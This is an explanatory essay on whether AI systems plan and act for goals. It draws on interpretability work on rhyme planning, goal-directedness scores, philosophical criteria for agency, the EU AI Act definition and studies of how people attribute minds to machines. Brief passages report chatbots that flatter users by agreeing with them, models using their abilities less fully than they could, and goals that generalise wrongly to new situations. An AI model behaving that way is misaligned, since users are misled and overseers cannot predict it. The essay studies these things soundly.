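Language models learn by predicting the next word of existing text, so they have a less obvious reason to look ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes two ways a model could write the rhyming line. It could improvise, writing one word at a time and finding a rhyme when it reaches the end, or it could choose "rabbit" first and write a line that leads up to it.

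Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the model, had expected it to improvise. They built an approximate copy in which 30 million "features" stand in for much of the model's internal activity. Many features respond to something people can name, such as a word or sound. The researchers traced which features had led to "rabbit" and found that some important ones were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

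They then tested this on the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the line ended in "habit" instead, and the words leading up to it changed to suit the new ending. Such changes at other points in the text did not affect the last word. In a random sample of 25 poems, they added features for either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line about the moon's "gentle light", adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

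That line makes sense but no longer rhymes. The model wrote towards the word the researchers had supplied instead of replacing it with one that rhymed. This suggests that the planned word guides the line more strongly than the aim of rhyming does, though the model may have been unable to replace a word the researchers were forcing on it.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or their method may have missed the plan. They say the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successes. So their study shows that this model sometimes plans a line of verse, but not how often it plans in general.

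*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to produce a certain word later, and the same representation must cause it to produce a suitable lead-up to that word. Finding a future word inside the model is not enough, because a probe could probably also predict the later numbers of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and the model doesn't need a plan to count. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes places in a model where a probe can read the coming rhyme from places where swapping in activity from another poem changes the rhyme.

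Hanna and Ameisen tested five models from the Qwen-3 family, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is", which should be followed by "an" if the word after that will be "accountant". The two smallest models always produced "a". Only the largest produced "an" more than 80% of the time when "an" was right. Features for words like "accountant" were already active when the models produced the article. Setting these features to zero made the models worse at producing "an", and multiplying them by five increased how often they produced it in cases they had got wrong. Neither change made much difference when the right word was "a", presumably because the models produce "a" by default.

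The same models planned much less when they wrote verse. Hanna and Ameisen gave them the first lines of 985 couplets. The larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but they did not fit the rest of the line to it the way Claude 3.5 Haiku had. *What's the plan?* (2026) proposes a simpler way to check for this by removing the last word of a finished line and having the model supply it again. If the model wrote the line to lead up to "trick", it should produce "trick" more often there than in other lines. The paper also reports that researchers can change the rhyme in many models by altering the models' internal activity.

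Planning may be easiest to find in rhyme. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) describes a search through small language models for other kinds of text that could be studied the same way, including code and cooking. Only rhymes had enough clearly separate features, probably because the training text contained so much poetry. The paper notes that the models might plan code or recipes in ways this method can't detect.

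### How fully models use their abilities

If a model fails at a task, it may lack the ability or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use its abilities and resources to achieve a given goal, and they measure it as follows:

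goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, choosing from up to five blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Suppose random choices give an average tower of 15 centimetres, full use of the model's abilities would give 17, and the model's towers average 16.4. Its score is (16.4 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.7. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

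To estimate how well the models would do if they fully used their abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading was typically off by about 10% of the block's height, or about 1 centimetre for a 10-centimetre block. Averaging 16 readings would reduce that error to about a quarter of a centimetre. The models took many readings when measuring a block was the whole task, but they all took far fewer when it was the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks only once, and three of the readings were 9.65, 10.17 and 10.29 centimetres. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but then started building without doing so.

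Most of the eight models tested in March and April 2025 scored below 1 on at least some tasks, but newer models may well score differently. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task. Telling one model to "really go for it" raised its performance, though not close to full use of its abilities, and telling it that the answer didn't matter lowered its performance.

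The score alone doesn't show whether a model plans or merely reacts. A model that stops measuring early may score low because it is acting on another aim, such as keeping its answers short, which its developers may have trained it to do even if that makes the tower worse. A model can also score high without planning, because the formula compares only results, not how the system got them. For example, a robot with the copied table would score 1 in its familiar room if it always took the best route it could.

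*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes. An openly available OpenAI model received a grid as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the model had not just learned a few layouts.

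The researchers then added a locked door and a key, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The model usually headed for the goal, but a normally useful object still influenced its moves, much like the rats that kept pressing a little for food they no longer wanted.

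Probes found a rough map in the model's internal activity, including approximate positions for the robot and the goal, and some of the model's next moves. After the model reasoned in words, the activity contained less information about the layout and more about the next move. The model's moves broadly fitted the decoded map even when the map was inaccurate, and we would expect an intentional agent to make this kind of mistake. But by Hanna and Ameisen's standard, reading a plan from the activity doesn't show that the plan produces the moves. Changing the map, as Bush and colleagues changed the arrows, would be a stronger test.

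### Do language models act?

Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are autonomous agents. In their view, an autonomous agent produces and maintains itself, has standards of good and bad that come from its need to keep itself going, and initiates its interactions with its surroundings. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds its cell from what it takes in, sugar is good for it because sugar keeps the cell alive, and it moves itself towards the sugar. A language model doesn't build itself, and nothing bad happens to it if it gives a wrong answer. Its answers are wrong by the standards of its trainers and users.

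This is a good description of how a model differs from a living thing, but it doesn't test whether something acts for the sake of an outcome. A bacterium could pass even if a simple rule linked changes in sugar to changes in movement, while the depth-20 program would fail although it works out where every move leads. Barandiaran and Almendros also argue that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it. This is no longer generally true, since models such as DeepSeek-R1 correct themselves while reasoning. They accept that giving a model memory, tools and a way to plan brings it closer to being the source of what it does, so on their account a system can partly meet the third condition.

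Chai and Railton are more willing to talk about agency in machines. They list seven capacities that come in degrees, including representing the environment, pursuing goals, planning and learning from results. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef has a few of them, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. Unlike a grain of sand in a current, both use what they detect to get something done, even if all three move in similar ways. Early chatbots only reacted to prompts, while the ticket-buying agent works out what it needs to know and finds it. People still set most of the goals, as a passenger does for a driverless car, but Chai and Railton don't think this stops the car from being an agent.

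In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) object to replacing a threshold with degrees, because we treat agents differently from things that only have some agent-like features. They say it can be up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. For something to be up to a system, its actions and goals must depend partly on that individual system's experience and learning. They don't require life or consciousness, and they think the language models of 2024 fell short but that someone might build an agent around one. An agent that keeps records of its earlier tasks and changes its methods accordingly would meet part of their requirement, though it is less clear whether it would also form its own goals. A rat on its first day in the laboratory can act for the sake of food, so the requirement seems better suited to showing that an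 agent has a character of its own.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* sets a higher standard, because it asks whether a model could be morally responsible. It argues that responsibility requires commitments that an agent recognises as its own. For example, people can be blamed for deliberately deceiving someone but not for harm they cause during an epileptic seizure. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without treating either statement as binding. The paper extends this argument to models that reason at length, since a model can write several solutions and pick the most common answer without judging the reasons for it.

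The example about promises is a good reason to doubt that a model is committed to what it writes. But a system can act for the sake of an outcome without being morally responsible for what it does, as a rat can when it presses a lever to get food. The paper's description of models as probabilistic mechanisms doesn't show that they never act this way. Lindsey and colleagues produced the rabbit couplet without random sampling, by taking the most probable word at every step, and the planning took place in the computation that set the probabilities. The paper also points out that training rewards a model only for matching patterns in text, but the Sokoban network shows that what a system was trained to do doesn't settle how it does it.

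### Why would it pursue the same goal somewhere new?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and one of Everitt's co-authors, accepts the intentional stance as an account of what people mean by "agent", but he doesn't think it can support predictions about how AI will behave in new situations. People who worry about AI often argue that a system could do something new and disastrous because it is an agent with the wrong goal. Suppose calling a system an agent means only that we can reliably predict it by treating it as having goals. Those predictions have succeeded in the situations we have seen, none of which was a disaster. Shah asks why they should keep succeeding in a very different one.

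For example, someone who assumes that the robot with the copied table is trying to reach the charger might predict its moves correctly on a thousand trips, then be wrong the first time the charger is moved. Shah thinks we need further evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works inside, a trend in how similar systems have behaved, or an understanding of the kinds of systems that training tends to produce.

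Someone could reply that we should call a system an agent only if the goals we attribute to it also predict what it does in new situations. This use of the word is reasonable, but it makes agents harder to identify. Before the system reaches those situations, we need some other reason to expect the predictions to succeed, which is what Shah was asking for.

Evidence like that of Bush and colleagues can provide part of the answer. Their network also formed plans in levels unlike its training levels, including some with extra boxes and some where walls appeared and disappeared. If we know that a network searches for routes, we have reason to expect it to find a way round a new wall. It is harder to find out which goal it will pursue. In the CoinRun experiments, a program that seemed to be after the coin was heading for the right-hand end of the level, and better planning would only have got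 it there more efficiently. Everitt and colleagues measured how fully models pursue the goal in the prompt, and they note that this leaves out any other goals that training may have produced.

### Which of these systems are borderline?

The Sokoban network clearly meets the broad definition of an intentional agent, at least while it is playing Sokoban, because it has information about where its moves lead and changing that information changes its moves. It is still limited, because it has only ever had one kind of goal. In this respect it resembles a program in the series that looks many moves ahead but has its destination built in.

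A language model is harder to classify as a whole because it produces different words in different ways. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model doesn't need the information that the capital is Austin to produce "is" after "The capital of Texas". Producing "is" is then a response to the preceding words, much as swerving was the tortoise's response to bright light. But when a model produces "an" because "accountant" is coming, the later word helps to explain the earlier one. The middle-sized Qwen models are borderline cases. They contain features for the planned word, and strengthening those features helps them choose "an", but without that intervention they often choose "a".

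Even the clearest examples of planning in verse cover only one line. They show that a model can choose some words to set up a later one, but not that it has a lasting aim in the conversation.

Agents built on language models can be clear cases on the broad definition. If the ticket-buying agent finds that one cinema is sold out, tries another, and stops looking when its user says she no longer wants to go, its behaviour depends on both the goal and information about how to reach it. If the agent writes out a plan, we can edit the plan and see whether its behaviour changes, which is easier than changing the activity inside a network. But it may be unclear how long the agent keeps a goal that nobody repeats, or whether the agent is the language model alone or also includes the memory and tools around it. By Barandiaran and Almendros's standard, the agent isn't even a borderline case, because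 it neither builds nor maintains itself.

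## Fixing a threshold, grading agency or leaving the boundary vague

People have handled the vague boundary by setting a threshold, by scoring systems on scales, or by describing typical cases and leaving the others unsettled. A regulator deciding whether a rule covers the ticket-buying agent needs a yes or no even if the case is hard, but a researcher comparing several such systems may not.

### Definitions that draw a line

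Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, wanted a definition to separate software agents from ordinary programs. They compared about ten existing definitions, found no general agreement, and suspected that each writer had started from the examples they had in mind. Some definitions were too broad, because if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every program senses and acts.

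Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in ways that affect what it senses later. A payroll program doesn't qualify because its output doesn't normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then waits to be called again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, but one that corrected mistakes as a person typed might qualify.

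A thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent, because it turns on the heating and then senses a warmer room. They accepted this result, remarking that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes." They thought that only mathematical concepts have sharp edges, and they expected their definition to fail in borderline cases.

The definition separates agents from payroll programs reasonably well, but it doesn't separate acting for a purpose from reacting. An agent's "own agenda" can be a goal that a designer built in, so a thermostat's setting qualifies. But Franklin and Graesser also list being goal-oriented among the properties of every agent, and explain it as not simply acting in response to the environment. A thermostat seems only to respond to its environment. They suggest adding requirements to define narrower classes, and they mention an earlier scheme that separates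 "regulation agents", which react to each input and never plan, from "planning agents". That division is much closer to the one between stimulus-response agents and intentional agents.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, published in September 2026, sets a higher minimum. An agent must have all of the following, at least in part:

- commitments that last over time
- perception of its situation
- a judgment of how much the situation matters
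- a choice among the behaviours it is permitted
- feedback that can revise what it does

The thermostat does not judge how much the situation matters. To do that, a system must use something beyond its current input, such as memory or a prediction of what an action would cause, and it must weigh the situation instead of applying a fixed rule. The thermostat keeps its setting in memory but only compares the temperature with that setting.

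A half-point difference on one feature can decide whether a system counts as an agent. The paper compares a chatbot that has no lasting memory with a chat assistant that has memory and tools. Their scores differ only on judging significance, where the chatbot gets 0 and the assistant gets ½. This raises the average over nine general features of agency from 33% to 39%, which is enough to classify the assistant, but not the chatbot, as an agent. The paper recommends flagging such close decisions and, where useful, reporting the other possible verdict. That seems right, since another scorer could reasonably have given the chatbot ½ too.

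### The voting age and the EU's definition of AI

An exact line can be useful even when it divides something that changes gradually. An essay in the New Statesman objects to such lines for poverty and degree classes but accepts one for voting. People mature gradually, and a thoughtful 15-year-old may make a better voter than some adults of 40. Still, few people want the voting equivalent of a driving test, so the law uses a birthday. The rule works even if nothing changes in anyone's mind on that day. Officials need only check a date, and they have no chance to turn away people whose opinions they dislike.

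An exact line disadvantages people who fall just short of it. Someone who turns 18 the day after an election can't vote in it, although she is no less mature than a classmate who turned 18 the day before. Similarly, if a first-class degree requires 70 marks, students with 70 and 85 get the same class, while a student with 69 gets a lower one. A university could avoid this by publishing the marks, but election officials can't give a 17-year-old part of a vote. An exact line is easier to justify when the decision has to be yes or no.

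The European Union's AI Act needs a line of this kind because it applies only to "AI systems" and certain general-purpose models. It defines an AI system as one that infers, from the input it receives, how to generate its outputs. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude some simple software, such as a database that finds last month's customers or a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's. A spam filter that learned from labelled emails is an AI system, even though it only reacts to each email as it arrives. So the legal line depends largely on how the software was built and how sophisticated it is, rather than on whether it reacts or acts for a purpose.

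The Commission didn't make the line exact, either. Its guidelines aren't binding, and in them it warns against applying the definition mechanically. The guidelines also seem to conflict in places. They list a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions by a hand-written formula as an example of a system outside the definition, but an earlier paragraph includes "search and optimisation methods" among the AI techniques that can bring a system inside it. When the Commission first published the guidelines in February 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025).

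A developer with a program near this line is therefore subject to an all-or-nothing rule without the certainty that an age limit gives. The disadvantage is limited, though, because the Commission says that the vast majority of AI systems won't face any requirements under the Act. Whether a system does depends on further questions, such as whether its use is high-risk.

### Scores on several scales

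Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score systems from 0 to 5 on four scales. Autonomy is how far a system can act without outside direction. Efficacy depends on how much the system can change its environment and on whether that environment is simulated, reached only through people, or physical. Goal complexity runs from pursuing one goal directly to managing many subgoals and generating new goals. Generality is the range of tasks the system can do. They call the four scores an "agentic profile" and don't require an agent to have mental states like a person's.

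| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These systems are older, but they show why a profile may not yield a ranking. Claude scores at least as high as ChatGPT-3.5 on every scale and higher on three, so we can call it more of an agent. Claude and the Waymo car also both score at least as high as AlphaGo on every scale. The other three pairs can't be ranked this way. The car has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude but less generality. ChatGPT-3.5 scores higher than the car only on generality, and AlphaGo scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 only on autonomy.

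Adding up the scores ranks the car above Claude, 14 to 13, but only if a level of generality counts as much as a level of autonomy. If generality counts double, they tie at 16. If it counts triple, Claude leads 19 to 18. We can't determine the right weights by examining the systems. The levels may also be unevenly spaced, so a step from 1 to 2 could be much smaller than a step from 3 to 4.

This problem would remain even if every score were exact. If one person is taller and another is heavier, we can't settle who is bigger by measuring more precisely. We have to know why someone is asking, for example whether they are choosing a bed or loading a small boat.

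Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mostly don't need a total, because they use the scales for different decisions, none of which a regulator could make well from the total alone. A system with little autonomy may need only periodic review, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. Efficacy affects how much harm the system could do. Goal complexity affects how to test it. People can check a simple summarising program by comparing its summaries with human ones, but they may need to study the inner workings of a system that balances many aims.

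The scores still depend on judgment. Level 3 of goal complexity is for agents that can break a complex goal into subgoals. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 3 for answering complicated requests sensibly, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say it lacks the reasoning needed to break down sufficiently complex ones. Grading also still involves boundaries. Four scales with six levels each have twenty of them, and a system at level 0 for goal complexity isn't an agent at all. But having more boundaries makes each one less important, because a mistake usually moves a system by one level on one scale.

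### Typical tools and typical agents

The linguist George Lakoff argued that people often organise categories around good examples, or prototypes, instead of definitions. A robin, for instance, is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Some people suggest treating "tool" and "agent" this way when talking about language models. We would then ask how closely a model's behaviour in a particular conversation resembles a typical tool's or a typical agent's, without deciding once and for all which it is. This is close to Sainsbury's idea that concepts work like magnetic poles.

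For example, some chatbots agree with whatever the user says. A user might say that the chatbot has worked out what she believes and wants to please her. This explanation treats the chatbot as an agent and suggests that she ask questions without revealing her opinion. A developer might say that training rewarded answers that users liked. This explanation treats the chatbot as a faulty product and suggests changing the training. Both explanations can be useful, and neither person needs to define "agent" to act on them.

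However, an example can be untypical without being borderline. A penguin is an odd bird, but it is clearly a bird. Similarly, a rat that presses a lever to get food is far from most people's idea of someone acting on purpose, yet it may be a clear case on the broad definition. Resemblance to a person can also mislead. A chatbot that writes "I want to help you" sounds much more like a person than the planning program does, but the words alone don't show that it uses information about the consequences of its actions. Prototypes help people describe systems and learn the word, but they are less useful for finding out how an unfamiliar system works, because we may be comparing the wrong features.

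### What people say about robots and language models

If clear cases are meant to anchor the distinction, it matters whether people agree on them. Psychologists have mostly studied harder cases, beginning with robots that look somewhat like people.

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, showed 106 Italian speakers 34 short stories about the humanoid robot iCub. Each story had three photographs, in which the robot might grasp, point at or look at something, and two explanations, one mechanical (such as calibration or a malfunction) and one mental (such as curiosity or a desire). People moved a slider from the middle towards the explanation they found more plausible. Overall they leaned towards the mechanical explanations but chose a substantial number of mental ones.

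Explanations that sounded purely mechanical were hard to write. Before the experiment, 14 philosophy graduates rated the sentences from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic), without seeing the pictures or knowing that the sentences described a robot. The mental sentences averaged 8.2 and the mechanical ones 4.3, close to the middle of the scale. Marchesi and colleagues then rewrote many of the unclear sentences. The slider measures only which of two explanations people prefer. As Marchesi and colleagues acknowledge, someone may prefer "iCub was curious" as a handy description without believing that the robot was curious. They didn't show people the same stories with a human or a thermostat in the robot's place, so we can't tell from the result how much people distinguish among the three.

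People also differ in how readily they explain robots this way, so *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2021) presents a revised test to measure these differences.

More recent experiments suggest that opinions about language models are easy to shift. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 US adults without special knowledge of AI to four groups. Three groups watched videos of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, corresponding to Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances. The fourth group watched nothing. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

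People who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine and tool videos changed some attitudes, such as trust in the models' answers, but not beliefs about the models' mental capacities. A second experiment with 604 people, nine months later, showed the same pattern. There, people who saw the machine video were also less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

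People rated the same models whichever video they watched, so a difference in the models can't explain why a video raised the ratings. The video might have corrected some people's mistakes, but it gave them no way to test whether a model acts for the sake of anything. The ratings are therefore poor evidence about what the models are. They show that many people haven't settled how to classify the models, as we would expect with an unfamiliar and difficult case.

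Some evidence suggests that people agree in treating humans as intentional agents. The review *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* describes a study in which people attributed intentions to humans significantly more often than to robots or computers. It also describes a brain-imaging study in which areas associated with thinking about other minds were active when people dealt with a human partner but not with an artificial one.

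The evidence about the stimulus-response end is less clear. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), people readily attribute agency and intentions even to very simple non-human things if they behave in suggestive ways. These attributions may not be literal, just as people who say that a car doesn't want to start don't mean it literally. So they don't show that people reject the thermostat as a clear case of mere reaction. To measure agreement about the clear cases, an experimenter would have to ask about a shopper and a thermostat as well as a robot, and ask whether people meant their answers literally. None of these experiments did that, so they neither confirm nor refute the assumption that people agree about the clear cases.

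### The programs at depths 0, 3 and 20

We can compare the approaches by applying them to three programs from the series: the hand-written table and the planners that look three and twenty moves ahead. None of the sources discusses these programs, so we reached the verdicts below by applying the sources' criteria ourselves.

| Approach | Depth 0 | Depth 3 | Depth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin and Graesser | Agent | Agent | Agent |
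| *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* | Not an agent | Probably an agent | Probably an agent |
| European Commission | Not an AI system | Unclear | Unclear |
| Goal complexity, from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 0 or 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Prototypes | Like a thermostat | Somewhat like both | More like the shopper |

If each program runs continuously, all three meet Franklin and Graesser's definition, because each move changes which square the robot senses next. The five-element minimum excludes the table, which only applies a fixed rule. The planners predict where moves lead and compare the distances, which probably counts as weighing the situation. If so, and if they at least partly meet the other requirements, both planners pass, because the minimum doesn't require any particular search depth.

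The Commission's guidelines exclude the table because a person wrote all its rules. Both planners resemble the chess program, but they also use search, so it is unclear whether the guidelines exclude them. If someone produced the table by trial-and-error learning instead, it would more plausibly count as an AI system than the hand-written planner at depth 20, because the Commission lists that kind of learning as an AI technique. This result would be absurd in a theory of intentional action, but it may be acceptable in a law about risky technology if learned software is harder to inspect or more likely to surprise people.

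Only the scale and the prototypes distinguish the depth-3 program from the depth-20 program. The three-square wall stops the depth-3 program but not the depth-20 program, so the depth-20 program scores higher for goal complexity. But a table filled in for that room also gets round the wall, so someone who scored only behaviour would rank the table above the depth-3 planner. A scale can therefore give a misleading ranking unless the scorer also moves the charger or reads the code.

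Suppose a warehouse owner wants to know which robots staff must reprogram whenever they move a charger. A threshold gives her the yes-or-no answer she needs. A program passes if it can use a new location without anyone rewriting its rules, so the table fails and both planners pass. If she wants to know which robot will cope best with a crowded floor, the threshold won't help her, and she should grade the planners by the obstacles they can get round. If a new employee asks why a robot has turned away from its charger, it may be enough to say that the robot is going round the shelves to reach it, as a person would.

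Her safety inspector may not care about any of this, because a heavy robot that follows a lookup table can hurt someone, while a planner that searches 20 steps ahead in a simulation can't. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale would reflect this difference. A ranking by search depth would put the planner above the robot, which is the wrong order for the inspector's purpose.
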